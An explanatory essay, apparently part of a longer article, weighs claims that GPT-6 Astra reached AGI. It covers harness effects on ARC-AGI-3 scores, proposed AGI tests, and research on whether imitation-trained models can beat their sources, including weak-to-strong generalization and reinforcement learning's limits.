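Part of the early failure came from the test software, or harness, which shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. After OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarize old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

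OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with this harness in September. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

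The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which TNW had itself printed, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol got its score in the Standard harness.

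TNW's headline is overstated, though. Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier, public games with retained reasoning and summaries. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the harder, unpublished games with the same kind of help, so most of the difference between their scores must come from the model.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another because it tests them all the same way. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

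Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization (carefully tuned instructions). That objection is more persuasive for tests OpenAI ran itself than for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize ran. Astra's notes from the games also suggest that it understood the rules. It invented a compact shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves, and in the Provider Adapter it used an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

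Newer models have come out since then. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on model rankings for late November, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The rankings are based on users' votes in blind comparisons, which don't show how the models would handle an unfamiliar game.

### Efficient by which measure

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions taken, a choice its designers call opinionated. Measuring cost instead gives a different result. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Large gaps in efficiency aren't unusual on such tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

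Prices will probably fall, so the cost is a weak reason to dismiss the result. A more serious problem is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a system makes in each game, while Chollet's definition takes account of all the experience the system has had. The unusual games are supposed to make earlier experience irrelevant, but a model trained on an enormous number of similar games could still learn quickly during the test because it had done most of its learning beforehand.

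ARC Prize believes that AI models have been trained on material resembling its two earlier tests, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to colors in its reasoning exactly as the ARC puzzles do, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Such training would raise the model's skill through data, which Chollet designed the test to prevent.

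Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this with ARC-AGI-3, and the unpublished games are harder to imitate than the grids were. On the available evidence, Astra can learn new games of this kind with no more trial and error than people need. This counts against the view that language models couldn't do so.

### Why a full score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and repeated this when Astra came close to a perfect score. Its reasons are that the test has a narrow scope and format and that its games are much simpler than the real world. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal. A new employee, by contrast, may face a customer who changes her mind, a rule that two managers interpret differently and a project that nobody has clearly defined.

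ARC-AGI-3 is more informative when a system fails than when it passes. A model that can't work out a simple game lacks something most people have. Passing demonstrates one important ability, but the model may still lack others, such as remembering next month what it learned today. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that the whole ARC series may measure a talent for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

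### Astra against other proposed tests

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. The paper responded to Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who had both said that AGI had arrived. It notes that neither gave a definition, test or threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

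The comparison is hard to score because researchers have not run many of the tests on Astra. For Turing's Imitation Game, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other proposals on its list include the Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nilsson's Employment Test, in which machines must do the jobs that people are paid to do. High scores in mathematics and computer use are relevant to general intelligence, but they don't show how Astra would do on tests it hasn't been given.

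The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped to formalize and verify it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would therefore attribute one system's achievement to another.

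Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has proposed more specific standards. Morris and colleagues quote his 2022 definition of AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's or better. He suggested five tasks to test for it:

- understanding a movie
- understanding a novel
- cooking in any kitchen
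- writing a 10,000-line program without bugs
- turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form

Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, later proposed ten varied tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited these tasks in his answer to Huang. He argues that a claim of AGI should rest on reliable performance across very different tasks, which a high score on one test, even a test of learning, doesn't establish.

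These lists tell developers in advance what would count. But cooking requires a robot, and Morris and colleagues don't think physical skills should be necessary for AGI. They add that passing all five of Marcus's tasks might not show that a system is AGI, although failing some may show that it isn't. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that formalizing proofs is at least partly within reach, but one case can't establish the reliability Marcus asks for.

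### Whether skeptics keep moving the standard

People who think AGI is here, or close, often complain that skeptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The complaint is much older than language models. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described a "chorus of critics" who answered each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying it wasn't thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, begin their paper by calling AGI a constantly moving goalpost.

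Chollet replies that the complaint confuses intelligence with its products. Researchers used intelligence to build a chess program, but the program is only a product of that intelligence. On his account, skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. Critics who once thought chess required general intelligence were mistaken, and they were right to stop using it as the standard once they found out.

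This reply works well for chess but less well for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize built to measure how well systems learn new skills. ARC Prize wrote in the spring of 2026 that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were "still well outside our reach". It also expected that people would continue to need fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games. Astra proved that expectation wrong within six months, as ARC Prize acknowledges. Skeptics who cited the launch scores as evidence of a basic limit in language models should revise their view, whatever they think of the term "AGI".

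ARC Prize didn't change its standard after the fact, because it had said before any model came close to a full score that such a score wouldn't be proof of AGI. But it describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", to be measured with new tests as AI improves. That makes sense for guiding research, though it means that no particular result could settle whether AGI exists. It would be more useful to commit to how many new tests, and of what kinds, machines would have to pass at the first attempt.

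The rules have also changed in a way that favors AI models. At launch, ARC Prize said its official results would use no harness and that a true AGI wouldn't need outside help designed for the task. It now publishes Provider Adapter scores on its leaderboard as well. The change is reasonable, since keeping a model's reasoning is a general feature rather than one designed for a particular set of games, but it shows that revisions to a standard don't always make it harder to meet.

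ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement next. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one. Most people have never made a major innovation, and hardly anyone could improve an AI system. ARC Prize's own definition of AGI requires only the skills that humans can acquire. If the new tests include tasks that ordinary people can't do, they will measure something beyond that definition, and the complaint about moving standards will be justified.

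## Whether a model trained only to imitate can give answers none of its sources had

A model trained only to imitate people can answer some questions that none of them could. In the most controlled experiments, though, it is much less reliable at this than at picking out an answer that one of them already knew.

The dispute over AGI is partly about whether a model adds anything to its sources. This is usually hard to test with commercial models, because hardly anyone can check whether an answer was already in the training data. Abreu and colleagues avoided this problem by building a small fictional world and deciding what each source knew.

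### Three modes of transcendence

Abreu and colleagues classify the ways a model can outperform all its sources by which sources already have the answer. One way is skill denoising, in which a vote removes the sources' scattered errors. It assumes that all the sources face the same mix of inputs and that every test input could have appeared in training.

In skill selection, the sources no longer have to face the same inputs. Lawyers write mostly about law and cryptographers mostly about cryptography, so a model can outscore both by answering each question as the relevant specialist would, though at least one source knows the answer to each question.

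In skill generalization, the test contains only inputs that never appear in training and that no single source can answer. A model can succeed only by combining what several sources know, as a lawyer and a cryptographer might work together to determine whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal.

Skill generalization is the only one of these modes that produces answers none of the sources had. A model's total score doesn't show which mode produced it, so outscoring the best source doesn't prove that the model came up with anything new.

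### When specialists write most of the text

Take the lawyer and the cryptographer again, with simpler numbers. Each is right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's, so both score 60 on an exam with half of each. Suppose each of them writes 80 percent of the text in their own field. At a temperature of 1.0, a faithful imitator answers a law question as the lawyer would 80 percent of the time and as the cryptographer would 20 percent of the time:

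$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

The calculation for cryptography gives the same result, so the imitator scores 78 and beats both people without any voting. If each person writes half of the text in both fields, the imitator scores 60, as the proof about perfect copies requires. If they write mostly about each other's field and produce only 20 percent of the text in their own, the imitator scores 42 and does worse than either person.

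Abreu and colleagues turn this into a condition for two sources, *a* and *b*. A faithful imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is the reward that source *a* earns on average on question *x*, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a piece of training text about *x* came from *a*. The expression averages over the test questions and is positive when the source who is better at a question also tends to write more about it. In the example, the lawyer leads by 0.6 on law questions in both accuracy and share of the text, which gives 0.36. Cryptography questions give the same value. With equal shares the result is zero, and with the 20 percent shares it is –0.36.

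In the proof, the imitator's margin over *a* is the average of $g(b\mid x)(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))$, because it differs from *a* only when it follows *b*. Its margin over *b* is the same expression with *a* and *b* swapped. Both margins must be positive, and adding them gives the condition.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the imitator will outscore every source. Suppose the lawyer has studied cryptography and now gets 80 percent of the cryptography questions right, and nothing else changes. The expression is still positive, at 0.21. But the lawyer now averages 85 percent, while the imitator averages 83 because it sometimes follows the cryptographer on law.

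Selection can also work where a vote fails, if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose one lawyer and nine other people write about a legal question, and everyone who gets it wrong makes the same mistake. The lawyer is right 90 percent of the time and the others 30 percent. If all ten write equally often, the right answer makes up only 36 percent of the text, and a low temperature makes the model repeat the mistake. If the lawyer writes 80 percent of the text, the right answer makes up 78 percent of it, and a low temperature makes the model give the right answer.

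The accuracy of an imitative model's answers depends on who writes about the subject, and those people may be wrong. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that a model will answer questions about bugs like an entomologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. In October 2023, GPT-4 answered a question about Virgos with a factual-sounding list of their traits. Cunningham expects similar trouble with conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the people who talk most may be the least accurate.

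Selection can at best match the right specialist on each question, unless voting also removes some of that specialist's random errors. So the imitator's lead on the mixed exam doesn't come from knowing any law or cryptography that was new to both people.

### A fictional world with simulated sources

Abreu and colleagues built their world as a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is an entity (a person, place or thing) and each link is a fact about two of them. They took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the real names with invented ones, so no model could have learned the resulting facts beforehand. The graph has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where someone called Glimmerhold died.

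Each simulated source had its own copy of the graph, which contained errors. The researchers made each error by swapping one entity for another of the same kind, such as one country for another. They then generated short paragraphs from each source's copy and trained a model on them. For denoising and selection, this model was GPT-2, which could already handle some English but had not been trained on the invented facts. The researchers prompted the model to complete each true fact and accepted only exact matches.

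In the denoising experiment, each source knew a random share of the facts. With 100 sources who each knew 20 percent, the model got more than 80 percent right when it always gave its most probable answer, because on a typical fact about 20 sources agree on the truth and the other 80 give many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1.0, the model was only about as accurate as its sources.

For selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each source a different accuracy in each cluster. Overall, a source knew just 1 percent of the graph in some runs and 10 percent in others. When a fact came up, the source wrote it down with probability

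$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

where *s* is the source's accuracy in that cluster and α measures how closely sources stick to what they know. At α = 1, a source who is always wrong about a cluster never writes about it. At α = 0.8, that source writes down 20 percent of the facts that come up there, while a source who knows the cluster perfectly writes down all of them.

Accuracy rose with α, and with enough specialists the model came close to 100 percent at both levels of knowledge. So a model can answer nearly every question about a subject correctly even if each of its sources knows only a hundredth of it. But the wrong facts in this experiment also seem to have come from random swaps, so voting may have contributed to the result. Widely shared misconceptions would have been a harder test of selection.

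### Questions that no source could answer

To test skill generalization, Abreu and colleagues used questions that take two steps, such as "What is the award received by the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis?" Answering requires two facts, who the screenwriter is and which award that person received. Each source had only the facts in a single cluster, so it could answer a question if both facts were in that cluster. The researchers used 80,000 of these two-step facts for training. In the test questions, the two facts belonged to different sources.

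The researchers used a larger model for this, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and also trained it on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. It learned the single facts almost perfectly but did much worse on the test questions:

| Method | Correct answers to the test questions |
|---|---|
| Naming the most common answer of the right kind | 20% |
| Standard training, answering at once | 34% |
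| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step first | Over 60% |

A program can reach the 20 percent baseline by naming the most frequent award in the graph, without identifying the screenwriter. If the model answered correctly whenever it combined the two facts, and otherwise guessed with 20 percent success, an accuracy of 34 percent would mean that it combined them only about 18 percent of the time. The estimate is rough, but a model that has memorized both facts evidently often fails to combine them.

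Varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference. Adding more examples raised accuracy steadily, but the supply is limited because each example needs a single source that knows both halves. Preliminary runs suggested that a larger model wouldn't help much.

Abreu and colleagues do offer a reason why a model might learn to combine facts at all. Picture a learner that can store every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and look up one after the other. If it prefers the smaller table, it will combine facts once

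$$|D| \ge |F^{(1)}| + \kappa$$

where $|D|$ is the number of different two-step training examples, $|F^{(1)}|$ is the number of single facts and κ is a fixed cost of doing two look-ups in a row. Two-step facts can easily outnumber single ones. An entity with ten facts leading to it and six leading away from it accounts for 16 single facts but 60 two-step ones. If two specialists split these facts evenly, though, each can supply only 5 × 3 = 15 two-step examples, and the other 30 are beyond them both. Narrower specialists therefore leave the model with fewer examples of how to combine facts.

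The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, which satisfies the condition unless κ is very large. The model still reached only 34 percent, so the bias toward the smaller table is apparently weaker in real training than in the argument.

### Writing out the intermediate step

The jump to over 60 percent came from chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Abreu and colleagues count this as skill selection. The model first identifies the screenwriter, using what it learned from one source. Once it has written the name, it faces an ordinary question about that person's award, which a different source can answer. Neither step requires the model to answer a question unlike those in its training data.

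That classification is about the steps. Neither specialist could have named the award, so no source had the final answer. The final answer seems more important than the steps in deciding whether imitation limits a model to what its sources could answer. People also make discoveries by combining facts that different specialists already knew.

The training examples showed the model how to split a question in two, and every test question split in the same way. Research is harder in this respect because a researcher has to find out which facts to join, often among thousands of irrelevant ones. The experiment didn't test that ability.

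Abreu and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery". If a model developed a proof method that wasn't a combination of things its sources knew, the method would fit none of the three modes. The best-known machine discoveries came from systems trained on reward, so they aren't evidence of what imitation alone can do.

### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Two years before the taxonomy, Cunningham had derived five ways for an imitator to beat people from a simple model of questions and answers. Three of them match the taxonomy closely:

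| Mechanism | How the imitator gains | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It averages out inconsistent answers | Skill denoising |
| Specialization | It answers like the people who write about the subject | Skill selection |
| Interpolation | It combines what different people know | Skill generalization |
| Priors | It starts with better assumptions about what patterns to expect | Partly skill generalization |
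| Tacit knowledge | It uses judgments that people can make but can't explain | None |

In his model, if one person writes down everything they have observed, a computer trained on that record that starts with the same assumptions will give exactly the same answers as the person. If the person writes down only some of it, the computer will generally do worse.

A model trained to imitate two people can do better than either. Cunningham gives a small algebraic example, which can be restated with café prices. One customer knows that a sandwich, drink and dessert cost $12 together, or $9 without the drink. Another knows the $12 price and that the meal costs $8 without dessert. Neither can tell what the sandwich costs alone. Anyone who has read both accounts can subtract $3 for the drink and $4 for the dessert from $12 and get $5 for the sandwich.

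This answer is right only if the prices simply add up, so a discount on full meals would make it wrong. Interpolation therefore relies on the learner's assumptions about the world, which Cunningham calls priors. The taxonomy's argument also relies on a prior, the preference for a smaller table.

A model with better priors than ours might find a pattern that everyone had missed. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on astronomical records that contain an unnoticed cycle. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on June 16, it should answer as an astronomer would, with the same mistakes. But if someone gives it the beginning of an observation dated June 16, it may complete the record with the planet's true position. A model could thus contain knowledge that people don't find because they ask it a question instead of giving it a record to complete.

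People often have tacit knowledge that lets them recognize a persuasive essay or an attractive picture but not make one. A model that has learned to predict their judgments could search for the essay they would find most persuasive. Learning to predict the judgments is imitation, but searching for the essay is closer to training on reward, because nobody has written that essay for the model to imitate.

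Cunningham also distinguishes grades of superhuman performance. "Strong" performance means a smaller error than the best single person's, which is essentially transcendence. "Super-strong" performance means doing better on each question than whoever is best at that question. He thinks reducing noise and combining specialists can easily produce the strong kind, while the super-strong kind requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

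He found little evidence for it in 2023. He knew of no clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately but no person could. The closest examples he had were tasks such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a television show. He thought a model might be able to translate between two languages that no one person speaks, but he hadn't seen this confirmed.

This is difficult to test, partly because many tests count people's answers as correct. If a model spots a dog that every human labeler missed, it is marked wrong. Cunningham suggests blurring photographs that people can identify and seeing whether a model trained only on human labels identifies more of the blurred versions than people do.

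### A rule with one case missing

A tiny experiment from March 2026 comes close to the astronomy example. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested whether a transformer could work out a missing part of a rule from its consequences.

Gray, who works at the company Kortical, used a cellular automaton made up of a row of 101 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every time step, a rule sets each cell's new value from the current values of the cell and its two neighbors. In the main test, the new value was 1 if an odd number of those three cells were 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by leaving that outcome out of the training loss wherever the pattern occurred.

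Guessing from similar cases fails with this rule. If the hidden pattern is 111, the right outcome is 1, but the three patterns that differ from it by one cell (110, 101 and 011) all lead to 0. Gray proved that several standard methods of predicting from similar examples can't get the hidden case right.

The training data still contained the answer indirectly. The transformer predicted four time steps in a row, using its predictions for each step as the input to the next. A wrong prediction for 111 would therefore cause errors at later steps, in cells that counted toward the loss. A separate calculation confirmed that two time steps are enough to determine the hidden outcome but one is not.

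After 50 passes through the data, the transformer learned the hidden case in 8 of 80 runs. Gray then trained it for 220 passes on patterns where it had failed at first, and it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. An analysis of two fully successful models confirmed that they computed the odd-or-even rule itself.

Success depended heavily on how the steps were linked. In another automaton, with 8 of 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the transformer passed its probabilities from step to step. Only one in ten succeeded when it first rounded the probabilities to 0 or 1, and none did when it predicted a single step. The automaton result is weak evidence about chatbots because language models normally learn to predict one token at a time from the true text so far, which is more like the single-step version.

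Gray's second test is more relevant because it used ordinary next-token training. The model received five whole numbers and had to identify the two operations that turned the first three into the fourth, then redo the calculation with the fifth number in place of the third. One of the 49 possible pairs of operations never appeared in training. For the four missing pairs that Gray analyzed in detail, the model's average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 percent, while simpler methods reached 18 percent at most. Without the intermediate steps, the model's average accuracy ranged from 6 to 33 percent.

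Writing out the steps helped here, as it did with the fictional facts. But the model had seen both operations in other pairs, so it only had to combine them in a new way. Even for the automaton, the training data included seven of the eight cases, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

Gray claims only that transformers are not limited in principle to guessing from similar examples. That is enough to refute the claim that the architecture rules out anything more. It doesn't show that large language models infer hidden rules from human writing, which is full of errors and seldom follows a rule as strictly as an automaton does.

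### Students that beat their teachers

A model can also outperform the teacher it copies because it learned something useful earlier. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, investigated this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

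$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. With a teacher score of 60 and a ceiling of 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but sometimes more than 40 percent when the two models were closer in size. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 percent.

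A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have recovered nothing, because it would have repeated every mistake. The students copied some of the mistakes, and when the teacher was much weaker, they often improved at first and then got worse as training continued. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying on language tasks by adding a term to the loss that favored confident answers, even ones that contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

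Burns and colleagues think the weak teacher's labels mainly bring out abilities the strong model already has. The strong model learned most of these from text that includes a great deal of competent human work, which they warn may have made their task artificially easy. The weak teacher is therefore only one of the strong model's sources, and the strong model can outperform it while still being less capable than the people who wrote the text.

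Later work mostly supports this explanation. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 471 versions of two language models, saved at different stages of pre-training (the initial training on text). They trained these versions on a weaker model's judgments of which answers were more helpful or harmless. Only the later versions outperformed the weaker model, and their improvement eventually leveled off. Yao and colleagues didn't test mathematics or programming, where the pattern might differ.

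In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved that a weak teacher can draw out knowledge in this way in a simplified network. Their proof assumes the student already has partial knowledge of the task, so it supports the mechanism but does not show that large language models use it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the method's limits mainly to the weak teacher and the training objective, and recommends stopping training before the student fits the teacher's errors too closely.

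*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (May 2026) fits the explanation less well, because it reports that weaker teachers can improve stronger students during pre-training, when a student has little earlier knowledge to bring out. But those students appear to have learned from ordinary text as well as from the teacher's predictions, so they too had sources containing knowledge the teacher lacked.

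## How much of today's superhuman performance comes from imitating people

When GPT-6 Astra outscores people on a test, imitation is only one possible reason. Its developer trained it on human text and then with reinforcement learning, and during a test the model may reason at length, use tools or search. Zhang and colleagues' theory of transcendence covers only the training on human text. If reinforcement learning adds abilities of its own, a modern chatbot can beat people for reasons outside the theory, and its wins are not evidence for or against it.

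A robotics experiment shows how easy it is to credit the wrong part of a system for superhuman performance. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) describes robots trained to do three delicate jobs, such as moving a plate of eight round tomatoes without spilling them. People steering the robots by remote control succeeded at most once in ten attempts. Robots that learned by imitating recorded attempts succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time, which looks like a clear case of transcendence.

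But an AI coding agent had written "guardrails", software that corrects risky commands before the robot carries them out. With the guardrails, the human operators succeeded 70 to 90 percent of the time. The robots learned from the corrected commands, and the guardrails also corrected the robots' commands during the test. The robots did better than people working without guardrails, but not better than people who had them.

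Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise the same problem, since they depended so much on the harness. Researchers usually find out what a component contributes by removing it and running the test again. They have rarely removed human data from a system that beats the best people, but they did so in Go.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its neural networks had learned first by imitating millions of moves by human experts, and then by reinforcement learning in games the program played against itself. During a game, the program searched through possible continuations, using the networks to choose moves and evaluate positions.

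*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games, starting from only the rules and random play. In each position, the program searched ahead and picked a move that was usually better than its neural network's first guess. The network then learned to predict the moves picked by the search and the winner of each game, which made the search stronger in the next round of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

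So superhuman Go doesn't require human games. But we can't infer from this how much human games contributed to AlphaGo's performance. They may have greatly reduced the practice it needed, even if it could have become superhuman without them.

AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation. Its network learned to predict moves, much as ChessFormer does, but the moves came from its own search instead of from people. The results of its games steered the search toward winning, so the moves the network imitated kept getting better. Transcendence doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero because people didn't produce its training data.

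Chatbots are more like the original AlphaGo, since they start from human data and then learn from reward. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a simpler system of this kind. The program observes a demonstrator and also collects reward from its own attempts. It follows the demonstrator when that seems useful and otherwise relies on its own experience, so it can outperform a weak demonstrator. But much of what people ask chatbots to do has no agreed score, unlike Go and similar test environments, which give a clear reward for every attempt.

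### How reward changes a language model

Mathematics and programming are exceptions, because a program can check a final answer or test code by running it. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

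In GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

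If all 16 attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems just beyond its reach. With this kind of reward, training can only strengthen solutions that the model already sometimes finds. Researchers disagree about whether it ever does more than that.

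### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that it doesn't. They compared models after reinforcement learning with the base models, the versions from which that training started. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

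$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Reinforcement learning raises its success on A to 90 percent but lowers its success on B to zero. These are the average scores on the two problems:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | Over 99% | 50% |

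The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

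With that many attempts, a model may get the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because code must pass a set of tests. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two competition problems.

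*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes effective reasoning patterns as arising spontaneously during reinforcement learning. But Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace one such pattern, in which a model checks and reconsiders its own work, to the base models that existed before reinforcement learning.

They did find that a model could solve more problems after learning to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In their comparison, imitation added abilities, while reinforcement learning didn't. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the imitator may have picked up abilities that DeepSeek-R1 gained that way.

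### What a reordering can achieve

Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, it can determine whether the model outperforms people. Someone who asks a chatbot a hard question usually gets one answer, and often couldn't pick the right one out of 256 answers. A model that gives the right answer on its first try can outperform an expert when its base model would not.

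Unlike lowering the temperature, reinforcement learning can also correct a mistake that most of the sources share, as long as the model sometimes avoids it. When chess players share a blunder, as in the earlier example, a low temperature makes the model repeat it. Training on the results of the moves would favor the right move, even though it is less common.

A limit set by the base model is also not the same as a limit set by people, because a base model may give some probability to a solution that nobody has written down. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so whether a model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts are practical. They present their result as a limit of current methods, not of reinforcement learning in general, and suggest better exploration and longer interaction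 with an environment as remedies. The models they tested are also small and old by today's standards.

The chess engine Nous provides similar but weaker evidence. According to Pebblebed's *Introducing Nous*, it drafts a whole line of play and revises it, without the search that strong engines use. It is rated about 1600 on Lichess after roughly 2,000 games. Reinforcement learning made it better at tactics, but its developer found that almost all the improvement came from giving a higher rank to winning moves it was already generating. The engine also seemed to improve least when the reward came from its own judgment, though the developer describes this result as close to noise.

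This is a developer's own report about one club-strength engine. Chess is also an imperfect basis for this comparison because a position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, so the winning move is likely to be among an engine's candidates even if the engine's evaluation doesn't capture why it wins.

By the same standard, AlphaGo Zero only reordered moves, because a random player has some chance of making any legal move. But if a random player has a one in ten chance of finding a good move each time, the chance of 100 in a row is 10<sup>–100</sup>. Before training, AlphaGo Zero could have made any single move in a superhuman game, but it had effectively no chance of playing the whole game. Whether reinforcement learning adds something new can therefore depend on whether one looks at single steps or complete solutions. Likewise, a new proof may consist entirely of steps that a model could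 already write.

### Experiments that found new abilities

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to combine steps it had already learned. They first taught it to apply individual functions to strings of text. For example, if one function reverses a string and another removes its first letter, applying them in that order turns "chess" into "ssehc" and then "sehc".

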